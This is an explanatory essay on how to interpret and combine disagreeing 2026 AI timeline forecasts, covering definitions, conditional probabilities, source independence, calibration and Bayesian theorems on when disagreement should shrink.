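# Combining disagreeing AI timelines: judging whether forecasts are independent and whether they support one window

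## What it would mean for timelines to converge

An AI timeline is a forecast of when an AI system with some stated capability will exist. Governments, funders and AI companies plan around timelines, but the available ones disagree widely. Dates for roughly human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of these forecasts agree with each other, and people often read the agreement as confirmation. This is sometimes justified, depending on what the forecasters mean by their dates and how they arrived at them.

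Two people with an identical picture of the next twenty years could give timelines a decade apart because they are dating different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists half a dozen events that people date under the word "timelines", including the first existence of a system with a given ability, its impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

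### The parts of a timeline

One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which draws on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and practised forecasters. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does.

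The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does happen, the experts' answers came to a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median date is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, here 2050. A forecast window is a range of years with a stated probability of containing the event, so 2039 to 2065 is a 50% window. If a forecaster gave the probability of the event happening by each year, those probabilities would form a cumulative curve, which starts near zero and never falls.

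| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The right-hand column multiplies the middle one by 0.8. This is rough, since it combines the medians of two separate questions and may not match any single panellist's view. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, so "the experts' median is 2050" is true only with the condition attached. The 2039–2065 window holds 40% of the overall probability.

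### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers collect answers from thousands of people who publish in the field, most of whom have no particular practice at forecasting. Standing panels such as LEAP question the same people repeatedly, which shows how individuals change their minds. Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter and revise a forecast, and publish a running aggregate. Modellers, prominently the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, express their assumptions as equations and compute dates from them. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the strengths and weaknesses of expert forecasts from groups like these and concludes that none seems especially reliable.

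Much of this work uses the time horizon, a measure that METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by timing people. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can complete, not how long it can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set.

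### Three senses of "converge"

People most often say that timelines converge when two forecasters name the same median date, or dates that sound the same. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) sets this beside the same estimate from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. But Amodei gave his estimate in January 2025, so his range ends in early 2028, before Hassabis's begins in late 2028. The two were also forecasting different things. Amodei spoke of AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, while Hassabis means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and suggests testing whether a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could derive general relativity.

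Even when two forecasts' medians truly match, the forecasts can differ widely. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2040 with a 50% window of 2037 to 2043, and another has a median of 2040 with a 50% window of 2030 to 2075. They disagree about most of what a planner would want to know, such as the chance of AGI by 2032.

Overlapping ranges are a weaker kind of agreement, because a range can overlap others just by being wide. Someone who knows nothing could say "between 2027 and 2100" and overlap with almost any other forecast. It also matters whether a range describes one forecaster's own uncertainty or the spread between different forecasters' best guesses. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts across all of the panel's questions. So even if every expert on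 the panel adopted the same forecast, about half of the variation would remain.

In the most demanding sense, beliefs converge when people start from different priors and move closer together after seeing new evidence. A prior is what a forecaster believed before seeing that evidence.

Timelines converge when the gap between them narrows, which may not happen even if they all move in the same direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that two members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their median dates for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, which would leave the gap between them about the same. In November the gap did narrow on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher" (roughly,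 AI good enough that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than go without it). Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that it will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Agreement is not accuracy

If two forecasters name dates thirty years apart, at least one of them has to be wrong by fifteen years or more. If they name the same date, both can still be wrong by thirty years or more, because agreement doesn't limit the error.

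Todd (2026), for example, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people selected for an excellent record on short-range questions), AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Their forecasts missed by different amounts, but averaging them would not have cancelled the error because they were all too slow. Company leaders mostly erred slightly in the other direction.

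Still, agreement ought to raise confidence under some conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), observes that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted toward earlier dates. It argues that the consistency of the shift across "independent" methods strengthens the signal. This is a good argument if the methods can go wrong separately, but the review also gives reasons to doubt that they can. It says that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. The firms investing the most are also often the ones making the most aggressive predictions, so their spending is poor confirmation of what their executives say.

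### What independence means

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst has read the firm's audited accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its major suppliers. The analysts in the second group give detailed arguments that differ from one another, but all three ultimately drew them from the same credit-rating report. Someone who sees only the predictions would count three votes for default from either group.

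Three votes that the firm will default are much stronger evidence when they rest on separate sources. Suppose the firm starts with a 20% chance of default, or odds of 1 to 4, and each source is three times as likely to look bad if the firm is going to default as if it is not. Three separate sources multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the chance of default to about 87%. If all three votes rest on the credit report alone, the odds only triple, and the chance is about 43%.

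The 43% figure is based on the extreme assumption that the second and third readers of the credit report add nothing. Bara points out that people can extract different things from one document, so a second reader may catch something the first missed. But together, the readers cannot learn more about the firm than the report contains.

In general, two forecasts are independent if their errors are unrelated, so that knowing one error doesn't help predict the other. Write $T$ for the year in which the event happens and $F_i = T + e_i$ for the year that forecaster $i$ names, where $e_i$ is the size and direction of the miss. The forecasts themselves can still be correlated. Over a hundred questions about a hundred technologies, two good forecasters will give early dates for the early arrivals and late dates for the late ones, so their answers will correlate strongly even if they have never met.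 Bara's formal condition likewise requires the reports to be independent *given* the true state of the world.

This creates an awkward problem for AI timelines. Nobody knows $T$, so nobody can observe the errors and check whether they are related. The wording of the forecasts is little help either. Bara proves that no method which looks only at the reports can in general tell repetition from real corroboration, since identical reports may come from separate evidence and very different ones from a single source. One has to find out where each forecast came from. (How to turn the answer into a number of independent forecasts is a separate calculation.)

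The AI Futures forecasters agree on 2027, but by their own account the "single biggest source" for the change in their forecasts was one METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the report, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is near 1.3, everyone who relied on the central estimate will have moved their forecast too far in the same direction.

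The time horizon raises a similar worry. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says other famous charts of an approaching AI takeoff often rest on METR's concept and data. He also argues, from figures released by OpenAI and Google, that the benchmark greatly overstates what AI does in real work. Whether or not he is right, a flaw in the measure would affect every forecast built on it.

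Forecasters can still reasonably use METR's work. One who ignored the best available data in order to be independent would usually be worse informed, and independence alone is worth little, since even a randomly chosen date has errors unrelated to anyone else's. But someone combining ten forecasts built on one dataset would be wrong to count them as ten pieces of evidence.

### Calibration, and why one event cannot show it

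Forecasters are well calibrated when events occur about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of their 80% ranges should contain the outcome. Calibration worsens quickly when dependent reports are counted as independent. In an experiment with language-model agents, Bara kept the evidence fixed at a single source and raised the number of reports on it from 1 to 32. Ranges computed as if the reports were independent contained the truth 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32.

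Bara could measure this because he had many trials with known answers. The arrival of AGI is a single trial whose outcome is not yet known. Suppose that AGI in LEAP's sense appeared in 2035. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of this by 2039, so it would be a surprise, but events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance still happen one time in five. The outcome would favour people who had given early dates more probability, but it could not show whether anybody's 20% forecasts come true 20% of the time. Adding forecasters would not help, because they would all be forecasting the same event.

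Questions that resolve sooner therefore have to substitute for the distant ones. In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth these forecasters expected over eight months had therefore appeared in under three weeks.

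Questions like this one can build a track record, but only for something narrower than forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues caution that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Forecasting a software benchmark to December requires a sense of the trend, whereas an AGI timeline also requires judging whether the trend leads to AGI at all. The narrower questions can also be dependent on each other. If one fast year settles ten benchmark questions the same way, forecasters who expected a fast year will look good on all ten after being right about roughly one thing.

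## The forecasts of 2026 and what each one predicts

The timelines quoted in late 2026 came from two surveys, one forecasting platform and a handful of individuals. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016, has the largest sample. It released its fourth round in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers date from December 2024, so they were 21 months old on release. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

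LEAP is smaller, but the Forecasting Research Institute can survey the same people again. The institute counts 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026. In the eighth wave, superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance. The superforecasters' median year for AGI, if it happens, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

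Metaculus has two AGI questions. According to 80,000 Hours, the February 2026 forecast on the harder one was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 responses. By 26 July, Metaculus listed October 2032 for that question and August 2028 for the easier one, which is about what the site calls "weakly general AI".

At the AI Futures Project, each forecaster publishes a separate distribution. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for the "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues focused on the superhuman AI researcher and on "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They gave top-expert-dominating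 AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which is presumably the range of their individual probabilities.

Hassabis forecast AGI in a magazine interview without giving a probability. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports the forecast as 2028 or 2029. In December 2025, he was still saying that AGI could be five to ten years away. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so it is hard to know whether "two to three years" is his median or a looser estimate.

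The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published two interviews in November. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1 in 3. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel interviews Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Median | Range or probability | Condition | Source |
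|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, Apr–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 | 50% window 2039–2065 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2047 | – | Same | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, Dec 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | – | – | Portfolio |
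| AI researchers, Dec 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | 2098 | – | – | Portfolio |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, robotics included | Oct 2032 | – | – | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Aug 2028 | – | – | Metaculus |
| Kokotajlo, Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Nov 2027 | 80% window Jan 2027–Apr 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Lifland and colleagues |
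| Halstead, Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Jan 2029 | 80% window Jan 2027–Jan 2050 | Same | Lifland and colleagues |
| Lifland, Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Jan 2030 | 80% window Jun 2027–Oct 2070 | Same | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures authors, Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | – | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures authors, Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | – | 35–65% before 2028 | Same | Lifland and colleagues |
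| Hassabis, Oct 2026 | AGI | – | 2028 or 2029, no probability | – | Tom's Guide |
| Christiano, Nov 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | – | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down | Patel |
| Erdil, Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | – | – | Patel |

Few of these rows hold both a median and a range, and most of the forecasters are dating different events.

### One survey, two dates

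AI Impacts' survey has two headline dates for what looks like the same milestone. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated by 2098. This 56-year gap is longer than the time from Hassabis's date to 2065, the year by which LEAP's experts think AGI is 75% likely to have arrived, if it arrives this century.

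The definitions hardly differ. In its 2023 round, AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should also be better and cheaper in every occupation. Nobody who accepts this can consistently date full automation of labour decades after high-level machine intelligence.

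80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines are better at everything, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a lag, but AI Impacts's wording, "could be built", is about feasibility. Respondents may still have read deployment into it. Only some participants in the 2023 round got the machine-intelligence question, so the two dates may come from different people. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

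The way a question is framed also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Both questions should give points on the same curve, but Sarma and colleagues find that framing can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

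The headline year also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts fit a continuous curve to each respondent's three pairs and then combine the curves. Both steps take judgement. The headline year is where the combined curve crosses 50%, which may not be the year the middle respondent had in mind.

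Whether AI researchers are more bullish than LEAP's experts depends on which of the two wordings is used. High-level machine intelligence is mostly a harder target than LEAP's AGI, because it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows them to cost five times as much. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree it exists, but this seems unlikely to add decades. The researchers' 2042 is therefore an earlier date than LEAP's for a harder event, and adjusting both forecasts to the same question makes the disagreement larger. If 2098 is used instead, the researchers are far more bearish than LEAP's experts.

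Forecasts that define AGI more loosely give earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a poll of 103 published researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median respondent expected it by about 2031. The sample is small, and the percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Because about a fifth of respondents think AGI already exists, the poll probably measures how people understand "AGI" as much as what they expect from AI.

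Metaculus's harder question is difficult to place on this scale. 80,000 Hours considers its definition both too strict and too lax. One of the definition's four parts requires general robotic abilities, which could delay the date because robotics lags behind other AI. But the definition includes no test of long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecast of October 2032 could therefore be earlier or later than the date the same forecasters would give for AGI as LEAP defines it.

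Definitions also change when people repeat them. In a footnote to its own post, the Forecasting Research Institute paraphrases its definition of AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, but the threshold in the question was the 90th percentile.

### Taking out LEAP's condition

The overall median of about 2057 for LEAP's experts comes from multiplying every point on their conditional curve by 0.8, the chance of AGI before 2100:

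$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before } 2100)$$

The left side equals 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional curve passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between, so a straight line gives

$$2050 + \frac{62.5 - 50}{75 - 50} \times 15 = 2057.5$$

The true crossing is probably a little earlier, because the curve seems to be flattening. It takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 to rise from 50% to 75%. The figures don't support an estimate more precise than "about 2057".

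The same method puts the overall 25% date at about 2042, where the conditional curve reaches 31.25%. The overall 75% date is where the conditional curve reaches 93.75%. That happens between 2065 and 2100, and the quartiles are not enough to narrow that range. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape as the experts', their overall median is about 2054.

Multiplying the median answers to two questions can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Say three panellists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100, and their estimates of the chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives this century are 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to a 40% chance by 2050. If the panellists who think AGI likelier also think it sooner, their overall chances are 12%, 40% and 86%, and the median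 is also 40%. If they instead answered the second question with 90%, 20% and 50%, respectively, their overall chances are 54%, 16% and 48%, and the median is 48%. If they answered 50%, 90% and 20%, the median is 30%.

The conversion is right if the panellists fall in the same order on both questions. They probably do, roughly, since someone who doubts that AGI will come this century is unlikely to expect it soon, but confirming this would require their individual answers.

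### Median dates and most likely dates

Some forecasts, most famously *AI 2027*, name a most likely year, which can be well before the median. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes the scenario as based on the prediction that 2027 was the most likely year for AI to automate coding. When Kokotajlo gave "around 2030" as his forecast at the end of 2025, the newspaper presented this as a delay of about three years. Much of that apparent delay came from comparing a most likely year with a different kind of estimate. Kokotajlo said the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication and were now only "a bit longer still".

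A forecast's median and its most likely year can differ because forecasts of a new technology are usually lopsided. The event can't happen before today, but it can be delayed almost indefinitely. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder puts 40% of its probability between June 2027 and January 2030, or about 15% a year. The next 40% stretches to October 2070, at an average of about 1% a year. His median is January 2030, but his most likely year is probably 2028 or 2029, and even that year has only about a 15% chance.

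The medians don't show this tail. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder are 26 months apart, but the dates by which each is 90% confident it will have arrived are 40 years apart. Somebody planning for the possibility that AI stalls would get very different advice from each.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures forecasts and Christiano's are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The August dates assume that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The Forecasting Research Institute's description of its LEAP question includes no such assumption, so the panellists' dates should already allow for regulation and pauses. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked researchers to make a milder assumption, that science would continue undisrupted.

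Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one requires two more numbers, the chance of a slowdown and the chance that the event happens anyway:

$$P(\text{event}) = P(\text{no slowdown}) \times P(\text{event} \mid \text{no slowdown}) + P(\text{slowdown}) \times P(\text{event} \mid \text{slowdown})$$

A forecaster might give the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If they also think a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Accounting for a possible slowdown changes the forecast from likely to less likely than not, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the technology are the same.

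In the AI Futures Project post that forecasts the superhuman AI researcher for 2027, Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They hope to prevent what they forecast, so their dates don't show how likely they think a pause is.

### Disagreements that remain

The slowdown condition cannot account for most of the gap between the AI Futures authors and LEAP. LEAP's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by the end of 2027 must be much smaller. Say it is 5%. The lowest AI Futures figure for top-expert-dominating AI by then is 35%. To bring 35% down to 5%, that author would have to think a slowdown about 86% likely, even if a slowdown ruled the event out entirely. Different definitions don't explain the gap either, because the AI Futures target requires more capability. That AI must be better than the top experts,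 while LEAP's AGI has to beat the 90th percentile. Part of the gap may exist because LEAP's panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic.

The two groups disagree less about when AI will be able to do long software tasks than about how long AGI will take after that. LEAP's median expert expects an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. These dates are close to the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, although nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. But LEAP's experts then expect AGI to take another two decades, even assuming it comes this century, while the AI Futures forecasters think automated research would get most of the way there in a year or two.

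LEAP's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would rank at least as high as agriculture's on forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technologies. That is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by then that their other answers imply. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second is based on medians, but some of the experts seem to expect an enormous effect from systems that fall short of the panel's definition of AGI.

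Erdil and Kokotajlo provide a cleaner comparison because they answered the same interviewer on the same day. Patel frames the question as whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. (An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI.) He summarises Erdil's answer as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as over 50%. Erdil's answer in the conversation is slightly different: 10–20% over "the next three years", which runs to late 2029. He is also speaking of a narrower event, a "software-only singularity", in which the loop runs on a fixed stock of computing power.

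They disagree about how far that loop would go. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that better AI could keep getting more progress out of the same computers through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would probably then accelerate a lot and gradually remove AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for so much data. Mowshowitz, writing the same month, is between them but closer to Kokotajlo. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

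Median dates make the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo look bigger than it is. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, yet both agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. Similar probabilities can produce very different medians when forecasters see a fast path and a slow path with a gap in between. Suppose two people agree that AGI will arrive either in 2027–2029 or in 2035–2060, with every date inside each period equally likely. One gives the earlier period a 55% chance and the other gives it 45%. The first person's median is late 2029 and the second's is 2037, so a difference of ten percentage points moves the median by nearly eight years.

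Erdil was the sceptic in that conversation, but on the LEAP panel he would be an outlier for expecting faster progress. He gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029, close to the chance that LEAP's median answers imply for AGI by 2039. His timeline is also more than a decade later than that of Hassabis, who runs the company where Erdil works, although the two may not mean the same thing by their milestones. Better definitions will not remove the kind of disagreement that Sarma and colleagues observe, in which people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

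## When different priors should lead to the same answer

If two forecasters answer the same question but give dates a decade apart, they have seen different evidence, started from different priors, or read the same evidence differently. Statisticians and economists have proved theorems about when such gaps should close. These theorems describe ideal reasoners who update by Bayes's rule, so they don't predict what AI forecasters will do, but they help identify which disagreements more evidence or conversation could remove.

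### Watching the same evidence

In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins proved that two people who start with different priors and watch the same stream of data will eventually make the same predictions about the rest of it. According to QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, this requires that neither person rule out anything the other thinks possible, though they can disagree by any amount about how probable things are. If the condition holds, each is certain at the outset that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the rest of the stream will shrink to zero.

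QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, the sceptic gives the next flip an 11% chance of heads and the optimist gives it 89%. After 600 flips, they differ by only about one percentage point on the next flip, but the largest difference between their probabilities for any event has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. A related theorem guarantees convergence for a coin with one fixed bias. By QuantEcon's approximation, this largest gap is about $5.85/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ flips, so reaching 0.05 would take about 13,700 flips. Two AI forecasters could likewise agree closely about the next model but disagree about where the trend ends up, and they won't have thousands of frontier models to learn from.

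If the condition fails, even unlimited data may not help. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 30% of the time and another is certain that it does so 70% of the time, neither will ever change their mind, because each will attribute any run of flips to luck. Similarly, a forecaster who gives language models no chance of leading to AGI can't learn otherwise from watching them improve, but one who gives them a 1% chance can.

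### Hearing what others believe

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge is a strong requirement because both people must know the two probabilities, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

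Aumann gives an example with four equally likely possibilities, which can be pictured as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3.

Each can work out the other's probability. Ann knows the card isn't the 4, so Ben's probability must be 1/3. Ben knows that Ann's is 1/2 whether the card is low or high. But Ben can't tell whether Ann knows his probability, because for all he knows the card is the 3, and then Ann wouldn't know whether he had seen the 4. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can disagree.

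If Ann and Ben take turns telling each other their probabilities, the disagreement disappears. Ann says 1/2, and Ben learns nothing from it. Ben says 1/3, so Ann learns that the card isn't the 4. If she had seen a high card, she would now know it was the 3 and change her probability to 0. Instead she says 1/2 again, so Ben learns that the card is low and changes his probability to 1/2 too.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and each person's information can take only finitely many forms. The paper also shows that the exchange can last any number of rounds, with both people repeating the same conflicting probabilities until they agree in the last round.

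Ann and Ben each use the other's probability to infer what the other has seen, instead of compromising between their probabilities. An online review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, published under the same title, contrasts this with haggling and gives an example in which two people who already agree should both become more confident. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and each sees heads, so both are 90% sure the bias is towards heads. Abigail then tells Benjamin her probability. If he knew they had seen different flips, he should go to 99%, and if he knew they had seen the same flip, he should stay at 90%. Since he doesn't know, he should go to about 94%.

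The review also shows that two people can agree without having shared useful information. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private, and each gives a 1/6 chance that the numbers match. They agree, and they could exchange probabilities forever without learning more, but if they told each other what they rolled, they would know for certain. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, though they are presumably common for people, since nobody can work out what a forecaster has read from a median date of 2040.

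Kokotajlo and Lifland do try some of this inference. In their early 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner than they did. They treated this as weak evidence, reasoning that they would have had good reason to doubt automated coding by 2029 if nobody at the companies had expected it.

The theorem is harder to apply when people may not share a prior. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, and thought this might be evidence against common priors. It might also just mean that they suspect each other of bias. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) adds that the proof requires common knowledge that people share a prior and that each of them updates on it correctly. AI forecasters don't have this common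 knowledge. Exchanging estimates can still pass on information that only some of them have, but as Aumann says, it makes little sense as a way to reconcile "innate" differences in priors.

An onlooker can't easily tell which kind of disagreement it is. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfect reasoners with a common prior, unless one claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So if two forecasters finish a three-hour podcast no closer than they began, their stated probabilities don't show that either is unreasonable.

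### When people read the same evidence differently

Much of the evidence on AI timelines is public, so private information can explain only some of the disagreement. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that two people who see the same unlimited data can still disagree widely if they are even slightly unsure what it means.

In a simple version, the world is in state A or state B, and each observation points to one of them. Carla starts with a 1/3 chance of A and Dev with 2/3. Both are almost sure that the observations are informative, but Carla expects close to 70% of them to point to the true state and Dev expects close to 72%. Each leaves a very small chance that the observations are uninformative, in which case any percentage of them could point to the true state.

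If 70% of the observations point to A in the long run, Carla becomes nearly certain of A. Dev's theory didn't allow for 70%, so he decides the observations are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If 72% point to A, Dev becomes nearly certain of A and Carla stays at 1/3. If the figure is 60%, both keep their priors. Whatever the data show, they end up at least 1/3 apart. Each also expects from the start to learn the truth while the other fails to.

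This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem guarantees only that Carla and Dev will agree about what share of future observations will point to A. They still disagree about whether the world is in state A.

Small doubts don't always have this effect. Acemoglu and colleagues show that it depends on how quickly probability falls as outcomes get further from what each person expects. If it falls as fast as in a normal distribution, the lasting disagreement shrinks along with the doubt, but with heavier tails it may not. They also show that two people's beliefs can stay very close for long periods and then diverge again, so a year of converging AI timelines is weak evidence that they will stay close.

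They use a search for nuclear weapons to show how more data can change what the earlier data means. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret programme, but residue in every building would suggest that the detectors were faulty. Time horizons could have the same problem. If METR measured a horizon of a year and companies still needed most of their programmers, some forecasters would conclude that AGI was close and others that the horizon was a poor measure of how close it was.

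### The trend and the requirement

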